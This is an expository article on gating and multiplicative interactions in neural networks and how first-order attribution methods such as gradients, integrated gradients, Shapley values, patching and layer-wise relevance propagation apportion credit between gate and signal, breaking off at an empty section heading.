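# Explaining Multiplicative Interactions and Input-Dependent Gating in Neural Networks

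## What is gating, and what is a first-order attribution?

Gating multiplies one quantity inside a neural network, the signal, by another, the gate, which the network computes from the input. A gate near zero blocks the signal, and a gate of one leaves it unchanged. Because the gate depends on the input, a signal can pass through for one sentence and be blocked for the next. Networks have had gates since the 1990s, and today's large language models contain them in nearly every layer. Gates are a problem for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because many of its standard tools give each input or internal component a single score, and there is no obvious way to divide a product of two quantities into a score for each.

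In the simplest case, a gate g = 0.5 multiplies a signal s = 4 to give the output f(g, s) = g·s = 2. Raising the signal by one raises the output by 0.5. The same change would raise the output by 1 if the gate were 1, and would have no effect if the gate were 0. This is a multiplicative interaction, meaning that the effect of one quantity is proportional to the value of another. The 0.5 is a gate because the network computed it from this particular input and might compute 0.1 or 3 for the next. A weight of 0.5 fixed in training would not be a gate, because it would halve every signal.

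### Where networks multiply

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. The original feed-forward layer, which has no gate, multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix of weights, sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

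A gated linear unit (GLU) makes two linear projections of x instead, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Dauphin and colleagues introduced it in 2016 with a sigmoid σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other functions inside a transformer, and the variant that caught on is SwiGLU:

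SwiGLU layer(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z·σ(z)

The symbol ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of Swish(xW) are the gates, the entries of xV are the signals, and W₂ mixes the products back into the token's vector. Without the Swish, the layer is bilinear and easier to analyse. The word "gate" is slightly misleading here, since a Swish gate can fall outside the range 0 to 1. A projection of about 0.74 gives the gate of 0.5 in the running example, and a projection of 3 gives a gate of 2.86. A negative projection gives a slightly negative gate, never below about −0.28, and a negative gate flips the sign of the signal. Gate and signal also come from the same x, so a change to the input that moves one will usually move the other.

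In Shazeer's experiments, gating gave a modest but consistent improvement. Prediction error on unseen text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU when parameters and computation were held equal. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, call SwiGLU a standard component of modern transformers, and the open-weight models of 2026 bear this out. The *K2-Horizon* family uses it in models of up to 375 billion parameters, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). So does DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports that its engineers had to restrain the product to keep training stable: they clamped the signal to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the gate at 10. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a relative called SiTU-GLU,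 as its model card, *Kimi K3*, records. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula, which for a gate projection z and a signal u is

[4 tanh(z/4) σ(z)] · [25 tanh(u/25)]

The tanh terms flatten out for large values, so the gate stays below 4 and the signal stays between −25 and 25. Small values barely change (a signal of 4 becomes 3.97), and the expression is still a gate times a signal.

Recurrent networks multiply for a different reason. They carry a memory from one step to the next, and gates control how much of it survives. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the early success of gating to one of them, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997. In its modern form the LSTM updates each memory cell c by

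cₜ = kₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·uₜ

where u is the new content, i is the input gate and k is the forget gate, both computed at step t. With k = 0.5 a stored value of 4 shrinks to 2, then to 1. State-space models such as Mamba have an update of much the same shape, with a decay factor computed from the current token. In either case the gates compound. Whatever remains of a value stored ten steps ago carries a product of ten gates, and each of the ten scales the effect of the other nine.

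These recurrent layers are back in large language models, mostly because they are efficient on long texts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has 93 layers. Of these, 69 are Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer with a decay gate for every channel, and 24 are gated attention (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). A 120-billion-parameter vision-language model from NVIDIA has 40 Mamba-2 layers and eight attention layers (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*).

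Attention itself is a gate too, although the name seldom comes up. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector from that token with a key vector from every token up to that point. It turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one, and uses them to add up the tokens' value vectors:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·vⱼ

The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is the gate and the value vector vⱼ is the signal. If the weight is 0.5 and some entry of the value vector is 4, the head copies 2. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. The weight depends on both the source and destination tokens, but once it is set, the effect on the output depends only on the source token. Unlike the gates of a SwiGLU layer, attention gates sum to one, so opening one partly closes the others,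 which matters for any explanation.

### Reliability weighting

There is a good statistical reason for a network to gate. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity and return x₁ and x₂, each with some random error. A plain average wastes information if one instrument is noisier than the other. Let r be the reliability of a measurement, defined as one over the variance of its error. Then the best combination is

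estimate = (r₁·x₁ + r₂·x₂)/(r₁ + r₂)

If the errors are independent, Gaussian and zero on average, no unbiased estimate has a smaller variance than this weighted average, as *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* sets out. If x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 6 have equal variances, each gets a weight of 0.5, so the first measurement contributes 2, as in the running example, and the estimate is 5. If the variance of the first triples, its weight drops to 0.25 and its contribution to 1, and the estimate moves to 5.5, although neither measurement has changed.

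The classic experiment on people is *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002). Participants judged an object's size by sight and touch together while the experimenters added noise to the visual information. As the noise grew, participants relied more on touch, in close agreement with the formula.

In this scheme the normalised reliability r₁/(r₁ + r₂) is the gate and the measurement is the signal. It counts as gating only if the system infers the reliability from the input, for example from how blurred an image looks. If the reliabilities are fixed in advance, the estimate is an ordinary weighted sum. Language models seem to make such inferences. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports tests of nine models on judgements of length, location, distance and duration. The capable models often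 adapted as Bayesian statistics prescribes, though high accuracy did not guarantee this. Behavioural tests like these do not show which gate inside the network carries the reliability, or whether any single gate does.

### One score for each input

An attribution method takes a model, an input and one number that the model outputs, and returns scores for parts of the input or of the network. A first-order attribution gives each part a single score and doesn't score pairs of parts. Most of these methods need a baseline, a reference value that represents the absence of an input or component. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the average input, a random training example, or a baseline suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. They conclude that every attribution relies on assumptions of this sort.

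Write f for the output, xᵢ for an input and bᵢ for its baseline. For methods that work on internal components, write a for an activation (the value a component takes on the input under study) and a′ for its value on some other input. The main first-order methods are then:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα |
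| Shapley value | mean, over all orders of adding the inputs, of f(inputs before i, and i) − f(inputs before i) |
| Activation patching | f(with a′ in place of a) − f(with a) |
| Attribution patching | (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a |

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input gives a rough estimate of xᵢ's contribution. Integrated gradients refines this estimate by averaging the gradient as all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline b to their actual values, which guarantees that the scores sum to f(x) − f(b).

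The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. To score input i, the method starts with every input at its baseline, switches them to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes when input i is switched. That change depends on which inputs were switched earlier, so the score is the average over every possible order. The scores again sum to f(x) − f(b). An exact calculation over d inputs needs the output for all 2ᵈ subsets, so for more than a few dozen inputs people estimate it from samples. Inputs outside a subset can be held at a fixed baseline or averaged over the values they would plausibly take given the inputs in the subset. Sarpong and Commey note that these two choices generally give different answers when inputs are correlated.

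In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, overwrites a single activation with its value from another prompt, and records the change in the output. Each component requires a separate run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all those changes at once from two forward passes and one backward pass by assuming that the output changes linearly with each activation.

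On a purely additive function, these methods give nearly the same results. Let f = 0.5·s + t, with 0.5 a fixed weight, s = 4, t = 1 and baselines of zero. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all attribute 2 to s and 1 to t, and patching either input to zero lowers the output by the amount attributed to it. The methods agree much less on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) note that such methods capture the influence of single variables but omit their joint effects.

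### Interactions, and the scale they depend on

To measure a joint effect, evaluate the function four times, with both inputs present, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither:

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

If the function is a sum of two parts, each depending on only one of the inputs, the terms cancel and the interaction is zero. A nonzero interaction means the function is not additive. For the gate and the signal with baselines of zero, the four values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the interaction is 2, which is the entire output.

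The interaction depends on the baseline as much as single scores do. For a product with baselines g₀ and s₀, the expression simplifies to (g − g₀)(s − s₀). If the gate's neutral state is open (g₀ = 1) and s₀ stays at 0, the interaction is (0.5 − 1)·4 = −2. Both this value and the 2 obtained with a closed-gate baseline are correct, because the half-open gate lets through 2 more units of signal than a closed gate and 2 fewer than an open one.

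The continuous form of the four-term difference is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂g∂s, which measures how fast the slope along the signal changes with the gate. Integrating it over the rectangle between the baseline and the input gives the four-term difference. For g·s the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the integral from (0, 0) to (0.5, 4) equals the rectangle's area, which is 2. The derivative needs no baseline, but it describes the function only at one point, and its value can be different elsewhere.

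Both forms depend on the scale used for the output. The logarithm of a product of positive numbers is a sum, log(g·s) = log g + log s, and a sum has no interaction. With a baseline of 1 for both g and s, the four values of the product are 2, 0.5, 4 and 1, and the interaction is 2 − 0.5 − 4 + 1 = −1.5. The same calculation on the logarithms of these values gives exactly zero.

For classifiers and language models, the choice is usually between probabilities and logits. With two possible answers, a logit is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), and a sigmoid turns it back into the probability p. Suppose each of two clues adds 2 to the logit of an answer, so they do not interact on this scale. If the logit starts at −4, the probability is 0.02 with neither clue, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. The interaction in probability is +0.28, so the clues seem to reinforce each other. If the logit starts at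 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, the interaction is −0.28, and the same clues seem redundant.

Vision-language models, which take both text and images, provide a real example. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four of these models questions with a passage that supported one answer and an image that supported another, such as a passage describing an overcast grey sky and a picture of a clear blue one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, and measured how far each source on its own moved the log-odds. A weighted sum of the two effects, plus the model's prior leaning, predicted the log-odds when both sources were present, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.69 for one model and 0.80 to 0.86 for the other three. The researchers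 fitted the weights only on cases where at most one source was degraded, and tested them on cases where both were. Adding a product of text evidence and image evidence changed the R² by no more than 0.002 in any model, so text and image barely interact on the log-odds scale. They must interact on the probability scale, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so how much a clearer passage helps depends on how strongly the image already favours its own answer. We can't infer much about the internal computation from either result, since these networks are full of attention weights, and a computation built from products can still produce an additive output.

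Some interactions persist under any order-preserving change of scale. With baselines of zero, the four values of the running example are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Under any order-preserving rescaling T, the interaction becomes T(2) − T(0), which is always positive. The logarithm cannot remove it because it is undefined at zero. A gate that can close completely therefore produces an interaction that no such rescaling removes. So does a gate that can turn negative, such as a Swish gate, because the same increase in the signal then raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others.

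## What do first-order attributions report when one signal scales another?

In the running example, a half-open gate (g = 0.5) scales a signal (s = 4) to give an output of 2. The output's gradient is 4 with respect to the gate and 0.5 with respect to the signal, so gradient × input assigns 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the gate and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the signal. The two scores add up to 4, twice the output.

The double counting comes from the product. Removing either the gate or the signal would remove the whole output, so each factor gets credit for all of it. Longer products inflate the total further. If a value has passed through ten gates of a recurrent layer, the scores of the eleven factors add up to eleven times the remaining value. Powers also inflate the total. Baniecki and colleagues show that for the function x₁ + x₁x₂², gradient × input counts the second term three times, once for x₁ and twice for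 x₂.

Patching double-counts in the same way. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, overwriting either with zero lowers the output by its full value of 2. Attribution patching gives the same numbers because the product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed. It is inaccurate when both change. If the gate opens from 0.5 to 1 and the signal doubles from 4 to 8, the output rises from 2 to 8, a gain of 6. The first-order estimates are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the gate's change and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the signal's. The remaining 2 is the product of the two changes, 0.5 × 4.

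Integrated gradients and the Shapley value get the total right. On the straight path from zero, the gate is 0.5α and the signal 4α. The slope along the gate is therefore 4α, which averages 2 over the path, and 2 × 0.5 = 1. The slope along the signal averages 0.25, and 0.25 × 4 = 1. For the Shapley value, whichever factor comes first adds nothing and the second adds 2. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1. (The two methods don't always agree. Of the term x₁x₂², integrated gradients gives a third to x₁ and the Shapley value gives it half.)

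A drawback of the even split is that it ignores the values of the factors. With a gate of 0.01 on a signal of 200, the gate and the signal also get a score of 1 each, and they get the same scores with a gate of 2 on a signal of 1, even though the first gate blocks 99% of the signal and the second doubles it.

### Shut gates and the choice of baseline

When the gate is closed, g = 0 and s stays at 4. Gradient × input then gives the gate 4 × 0 = 0 and the signal 0 × 4 = 0. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, from a zero baseline, also give zero to both. The Shapley result follows from an axiom that Sarpong and Commey list as missingness, under which an input equal to its baseline scores zero. Yet opening the gate to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 4. This effect shows up in the plain gradient, which is 4 along the gate, and in patching in the gate's value from a prompt on which it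 was open. Someone looking for components that suppress an answer would miss this gate if they ranked components by gradient × input, integrated gradients or the Shapley value.

A different baseline changes the result. For a product of two factors, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree from any baseline (g₀, s₀), and their scores are

gate: (g − g₀)(s + s₀)/2

signal: (s − s₀)(g + g₀)/2

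Each score is the change in one factor times the average of the other factor's two values. If the gate's neutral state is open (g₀ = 1, s₀ = 0), the half-open gate's score is −0.5 × 4/2 = −1 and the signal's is 4 × 1.5/2 = 3. The sum is still 2, but the gate's score has changed sign.

| Method | Gate, signal at g = 0.5 | Gate, signal at g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 0.5 | 4, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
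| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The same, baseline (0.5, 0) | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |
| The same, baseline (1, 0) | −1, 3 | −2, 2 |

With the open baseline, the shut gate gets a nonzero attribution, −2. With a baseline of 0.5, which might be the gate's average over a dataset, the half-open gate gets zero and the signal gets all the attribution. None of these rows is wrong. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), and regard the results from two baselines as valid answers to different comparisons. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with a baseline of (1, 0).

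For a gate, it's often unclear which baseline to use. The neutral state could be an open gate, which leaves the signal unchanged, or a closed one, which blocks it. In a SwiGLU layer, setting the token's vector to zero both closes the gate and removes the signal, so using the usual all-zeros baseline implicitly chooses a closed gate with no signal. Some baselines may also describe states that the network never enters. For example, there may be no real input that opens the gate wide while the signal is absent. Some attribution rules avoid the question by adopting a convention that credits only one factor.

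Whatever the baseline, additive scores also can't show whether a model multiplies its inputs or adds them. At g = 0.5 and s = 4, the product gs and the sum h = 2g + s/4 both equal 2, and from a zero baseline both give Shapley values of 1 for the gate and 1 for the signal. But if the gate closes, the product falls to 0 while h falls to 1, and if the signal doubles, the product rises to 4 while h rises to 3. Sarpong and Commey describe additive attributions as a linear stand-in for the model, which adds up the scores of whichever inputs are present. For the product, the stand-in gives 0 with neither input, 1 with only the gate, 1 with only the signal, and 2 with both. The true values are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and no pair of scores fits all four.

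### Two instruments that agree

Reliability weighting hides the gate more thoroughly. Take two instruments with reliabilities r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1, so that the first measurement has a weight of 4/5 = 0.8 in the estimate. Differentiating the formula for the estimate gives its slope along the first reliability:

∂(estimate)/∂r₁ = r₂(x₁ − x₂)/(r₁ + r₂)²

If both instruments read 10, the estimate is 10 and its slope with respect to the reliability is zero. If they read 10 and 5, the estimate is 9 and the slope is 1 × 5/25 = 0.2. The reliability gives x₁ a weight of 0.8 in both cases, but the slopes differ because shifting weight from one instrument to the other doesn't change the estimate when their readings agree.

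Gradient × input does not double count here. For readings of 10 and 5, it assigns 8 and 1 to the measurements and 0.8 and −0.8 to the reliabilities, and these scores add up to the estimate of 9. The reliability scores cancel because only the ratio of the reliabilities matters, so multiplying both by the same number does not change the estimate. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the scores capture the weighting.

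The Shapley value needs a baseline other than zero, since two reliabilities of zero make the formula 0/0. One option is a baseline of equal trust, with both reliabilities at 1 and both measurements at 0. If both instruments read 10, raising r₁ from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the estimate when only the first measurement is set to its reading, subtracts 3 when only the second is, and changes nothing when both or neither are. These effects average to zero, so r₁ gets a score of zero even though it changes the estimate in two of the four cases. For readings of 10 and 5, the same calculation gives r₁ a score of 0.75.

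The same algebra applies to attention. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the corresponding entries of their value vectors are 10 and 5, the output is 9. The derivative of the output with respect to the first token's attention score (before softmax) is 0.8 × 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 0.8. If both entries are 10, the derivative is zero, whatever the attention weights are.

Averaging over a dataset, which is how people usually rank components, makes the problem worse. Suppose half of the cases have readings of 10 and 5 and the other half have 5 and 10. The slope along r₁ is 0.2 in the first half and −0.2 in the second, so it averages zero. Gradient × input gives the measurements average scores of 6 and 1.5 and gives both reliabilities zero, although the reliabilities set the weights in every case. We should expect this cancellation in real data, because two unbiased instruments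 disagree in either direction about equally. The same cancellation occurs for an ordinary gate if its signal is −4 as often as 4, because its Shapley value is then −1 as often as 1.

Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the sign. It also measures how much r₁ changes the output, which is slightly different from how much it changes the weights. In a dataset where the instruments nearly always agree, the average absolute slope along r₁ is small, so the reliability looks unimportant even if the weights vary widely from case to case.

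### Networks that learn the weighting

Trained networks do weight cues by reliability, and some do so without multiplication in their design. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained networks with one layer of 200 ReLU units to combine two cues about the same quantity. Each cue was a set of noisy spike counts from 50 simulated neurons, each of which fired most for its own preferred value. A gain that varied from trial to trial set how strongly a population fired, and stronger firing made the cue more reliable. The feedback during training included only the true value of the quantity, not the reliability of the cues.

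In the most demanding test, Orhan and Ma trained the network on just 50 examples, in which the two gains were always equal, either both 5 or both 25. They then tested it on every combination of gains from 5 to 25 in steps of 5. Its error was 10.9% above that of the optimal estimate. When they made the cues conflict slightly, the network correctly gave more weight to the more reliable cue across gain ratios from one fifth to five. It can't have learned this weighting from examples with unequal gains, because it saw none in training, and a plain average of the two cues would have done well on the examples it did see.

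The input format is part of the explanation. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is the average preferred value of all the spikes from both populations. Forty spikes centred on 10 and ten centred on 5 give 450/50 = 9, the same answer as the two instruments above. The spike counts already act as the weights, so the network mainly has to approximate a division by the total. Orhan and Ma also point out that multiplying both gains by the same number leaves the target unchanged, which helps the network generalise. The slope problem remains in this format. One more spike moves the estimate by roughly (preferred value − estimate)/(total spikes), so a spike from a neuron that prefers exactly 9 makes the estimate more certain but has a slope of zero.

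The gate in such a network is hard to locate. In tasks where the target doesn't depend on the overall gain, Orhan and Ma found that higher gains left fewer hidden units active, but those units responded more strongly, and mean activity barely changed. The sparsity of the whole layer encoded reliability, so no single unit's attribution score could represent it. To check that the layer retained this information, they froze it, fed its output into a new network alongside a third cue, and trained only the rest. The combined network weighted all three cues nearly optimally, which required information about the combined reliability of the first two.

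The hidden layer had to learn this. With random, untrained input weights, the networks' error was more than double the optimal error. The trained ReLU networks didn't need explicit products, though. Earlier hand-designed networks for most such tasks multiplied pairs of inputs, so the number of hidden units grew at least with the square of the number of inputs. The number of hidden units the trained networks needed grew more slowly than the number of inputs.

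Later work on small networks supports this. In *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, a trained network called MultiNet received slightly conflicting visual and vestibular signals about motion, and its estimates were biased towards the more reliable signal. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, review several such studies and conclude that plain feedforward networks suffice for optimal cue combination. Neuroscientists had proposed a dedicated mechanism, divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's activity is divided by that of a whole population, and Ghosh and Butler note that brains may still use it.

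*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested how six large open vision-language models combined an image and a sentence to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a more or less blurred blob, and the sentence gave an interval of varying width that pointed to a slightly different position. The researchers calculated the ideal weight for the image from each model's errors when it was given only the image or only the sentence. In all six models the actual weight rose with the ideal weight, but too slowly, with slopes between 0.11 and 0.82 instead of the ideal 1.

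The averages also hid how the models combined the text and the image. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. An image weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others. That is closer to switching between the sources than to blending them, and neither a mean weight nor a mean attribution distinguishes the two. Barua and colleagues found better evidence of blending. In their four models, a rule that followed the more confident source explained only 45% to 61% of the variation in preference, much less than the weighted sum did. However, a graded preference in log-odds can still produce an all-or-nothing reply.

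On a maze task in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect from text and much worse from images, but it didn't discount the image enough when it had both. By contrast, Llama-4 Maverick's errors were smaller than those of the reliability-weighted average, so it was probably combining the cues in some nonlinear way.

### In defence of single scores

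First-order scores take much less compute than pairwise scores. A model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, while attribution patching scores all the components at once. The ranking is often good enough to find parts that matter. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied what vision-language models do when an image contradicts their expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In each of eleven open models, they used a first-order score to select the 20 attention heads whose outputs pushed most strongly towards the image's answer. Replacing those outputs with their averages reversed between 1.8% and 25.2% of the decisions in which the model had followed the image. Within each model, this was more than any random set of heads they tried. The highest figure for a random set in any model was 6.5%.

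This supports using the scores as a filter, but it doesn't show that the filter catches everything, since a head behind a closed gate would score near zero and be filtered out. The size of the errors inside language models has to be measured separately.

A more principled defence is also available: a score of zero for r₁ when the instruments agree correctly indicates that a small change in r₁ would not move the estimate. The score is wrong only as a measure of how much the estimate relies on the first instrument. It is therefore useful to someone deciding whether to recalibrate an instrument before reporting this one result, but predicting what will happen when the instrument breaks requires a measure of reliance.

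On some scales, a single score loses very little. Suppose the true value is either 10 or 5. If the errors are Gaussian, a measurement x with reliability r moves the log-odds towards 10 by 5r(x − 7.5). A second, independent measurement adds its own term. The first instrument's reliability still multiplies its own measurement, but it no longer affects how much the second one counts. Barua and colleagues rely on this when they say that weighting is implicit in such choices, because a less reliable source contributes weaker evidence.

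Vankadaru and DuTell tested for something similar. They blurred the images or added noise, and measured how strongly each model favored the usual answer when it had no image. They then looked at how image clarity and this preference affected the odds that the model would answer from the image instead. A clearer image raised those odds in all eleven open models and in three commercial ones, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In the open models, the effects of clarity and preference added up in log-odds with no detectable interaction, so one score for each describes their joint effect well. Together they accounted for only 3% to 10% of the held-out deviance, a measure of the variation in outcomes, so neither helps much in predicting an individual case.

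The clarity score works here partly because of how Vankadaru and DuTell defined the outcome. They asked whether the image won, and a clearer image always makes that more likely. If they had asked whether the model answered "eagle" on a set of half eagle and half parrot images, clarity would have raised the odds of that answer for the eagle images and lowered them for the parrot images, so its average effect would have been close to zero.

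## Should the gate or the signal receive the credit?

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value use a baseline to divide the running example's output of 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that began with image classifiers in 2015, uses explicit rules instead. It takes the model's output as the total relevance and moves it backward one layer at a time. Each neuron passes on all the relevance it receives to the neurons that feed it, so the input scores add up to the output, apart from a share that ends up in constant bias terms. In a weighted sum, each input's share is proportional to its term. If 0.5·s + t = 3, with s = 4 and t = 1, then s receives 2 and t receives 1. A product isn't a sum of terms, so LRP needs a separate rule for multiplication.

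Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four such rules. For a product of a gate g and a signal s with relevance R, they are:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | g = 0.5, s = 4 | g = 0.5, s = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0, 2 | 0, −2 |
| Half | R/2 | R/2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Proportional | R·g/(g + s) | R·s/(g + s) | 0.22, 1.78 | 0.29, −2.29 |
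| Absolute-value | R·\|g\|/(\|g\| + \|s\|) | R·\|s\|/(\|g\| + \|s\|) | 0.22, 1.78 | −0.22, −1.78 |

The proportional and absolute-value rules agree whenever the gate and the signal have the same sign. When the signs differ, the proportional rule gives one factor a score with the opposite sign from the output, and the scores become very large when the gate and signal nearly cancel. At g = 0.5 and s = −0.4, it divides an output of −0.2 into −1 for the gate and 0.8 for the signal. Both rules also depend on how the gate and signal are scaled. Doubling a gate of 0.5 and halving a signal of 4 leaves the output at 2 but changes the scores from 0.22 and 1.78 to 0.67 and 1.33.

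The other two rules give scores that a baseline can also produce. The half rule gives the same result as the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. Signal-take-all matches a baseline of (0.5, 0), in which the gate has its actual value and the signal is zero.

### The argument for signal-take-all

The informal argument for crediting the signal is that a gate controls the flow of information and isn't itself information. Arras and colleagues add a formal argument from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory used to derive LRP rules. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below it and approximates that function linearly around a nearby root, a point where the function is zero. Each lower neuron's share of the relevance is its distance from the root times the slope at the root.

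In an LSTM the gate is a sigmoid and the signal is usually a tanh, so the function is c·σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s), where z_g and z_s are the values before the nonlinearities and c is a constant. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is. The nearest root is (z_g, 0), which has the same z_g as the actual point, so the gate's share is zero. If the signal is linear, its share is exactly the whole output, which is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4. With a tanh, the approximation is inexact because the function flattens out for large values.

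This argument doesn't carry over to the gates of current language models. A Swish gate is zero when its projection is zero, so a SwiGLU product also has roots where the gate is closed. In the running example, the gate's projection is about 0.74 and the signal is 4, so the nearest root is where the gate is closed. The slope along the projection at that root is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the gate receives 0.74 × 2 = 1.48 and the signal receives nothing, with an approximation error of 0.52. The gate therefore receives most of the credit, whereas an LSTM's gate receives none under the same reasoning.

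### Treating the gate as a constant

Signal-take-all is easy to implement because it amounts to treating the gate as a constant in the backward pass, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. If we write the product as [g]·s, where the brackets mark a number that the software does not differentiate, the output is still 2. The slope along the signal is 0.5 and the slope along the gate is zero, so gradient × input gives the signal 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the gate 0. For the half rule, the product becomes 0.5·(g·s) + 0.5·[g·s], which has the same value as g·s but half the slopes, so gradient × input gives the gate and the signal 1 each instead of 2 each.

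Scores computed with a constant gate have a clear meaning. They measure how much of the output would disappear if the signal fell to zero while the gate stayed the same. But an input that acts only through the gate gets no credit, even if removing it changes the output. Suppose a network averages the readings of two instruments, weighted by reliability. Each instrument has a reliability of 1 by default, but a label marks the first as recently calibrated, which raises its reliability to 4. If the instruments read 10 and 5, the estimate is 9 with the label and 7.5 without it. Signal-take-all assigns 8 and 1 to the readings and zero to the label.

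Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues encountered this problem in a small game. An agent moved left or right along a line and collected coins, which counted only if it had already picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the record of an episode. The network stored the moneybag event and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The moneybag received no relevance under the signal-take-all rule, but the half and proportional rules assigned relevance to both the moneybag and the moves that led to it.

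The LSTM in this game was unusual because outside inputs could not reach its gates directly. In an ordinary LSTM, a word feeds both the gates and the signal, so a word that acts like a gate can still receive credit through the signal. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) found this for negation. In 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that a sentiment model classed as negative, signal-take-all gave the negation an average score of 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word an average of −1.4.

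### The recurrent-network tests of 2019

The same study compared the rules on tasks with a known answer. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two numbers from a longer sequence, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. A good explanation should give each of the two numbers a score that rises or falls with its value. They also tested the rules on a larger LSTM that classified film reviews. They deleted up to three words per sentence, most relevant first, and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion by brute-force search over single words scores 100.

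| Method | Addition: correlation for first, second number | Subtraction: the same | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 97 |
| Half | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | −3 |
| Proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15 |
| Absolute-value | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.01, −0.23 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 66 |

Compounding probably explains much of the half rule's failure. Each forget gate on the way back takes half of the relevance, so a number stored ten steps earlier receives only 1/1024 of it, and the rest goes to whatever set the gates. The Shapley value would give the number and each of the ten gates 1/11. Under the half rule, the number's share also changes with its distance, which varies between sequences and so distorts the scores. In both tasks the half rule did better on the second number, which had fewer gates between it and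 the output.

The design of the arithmetic tasks also favours signal-take-all. In the classic version of the addition task, explicit markers act as gates by indicating which numbers to add. The researchers removed them because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should receive, which is the point on which the rules disagree. The film reviews are a fairer test, and signal-take-all did best there too. Its results on the arithmetic tasks got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the network then used its gates to store the numbers.

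### From Mamba to transformers

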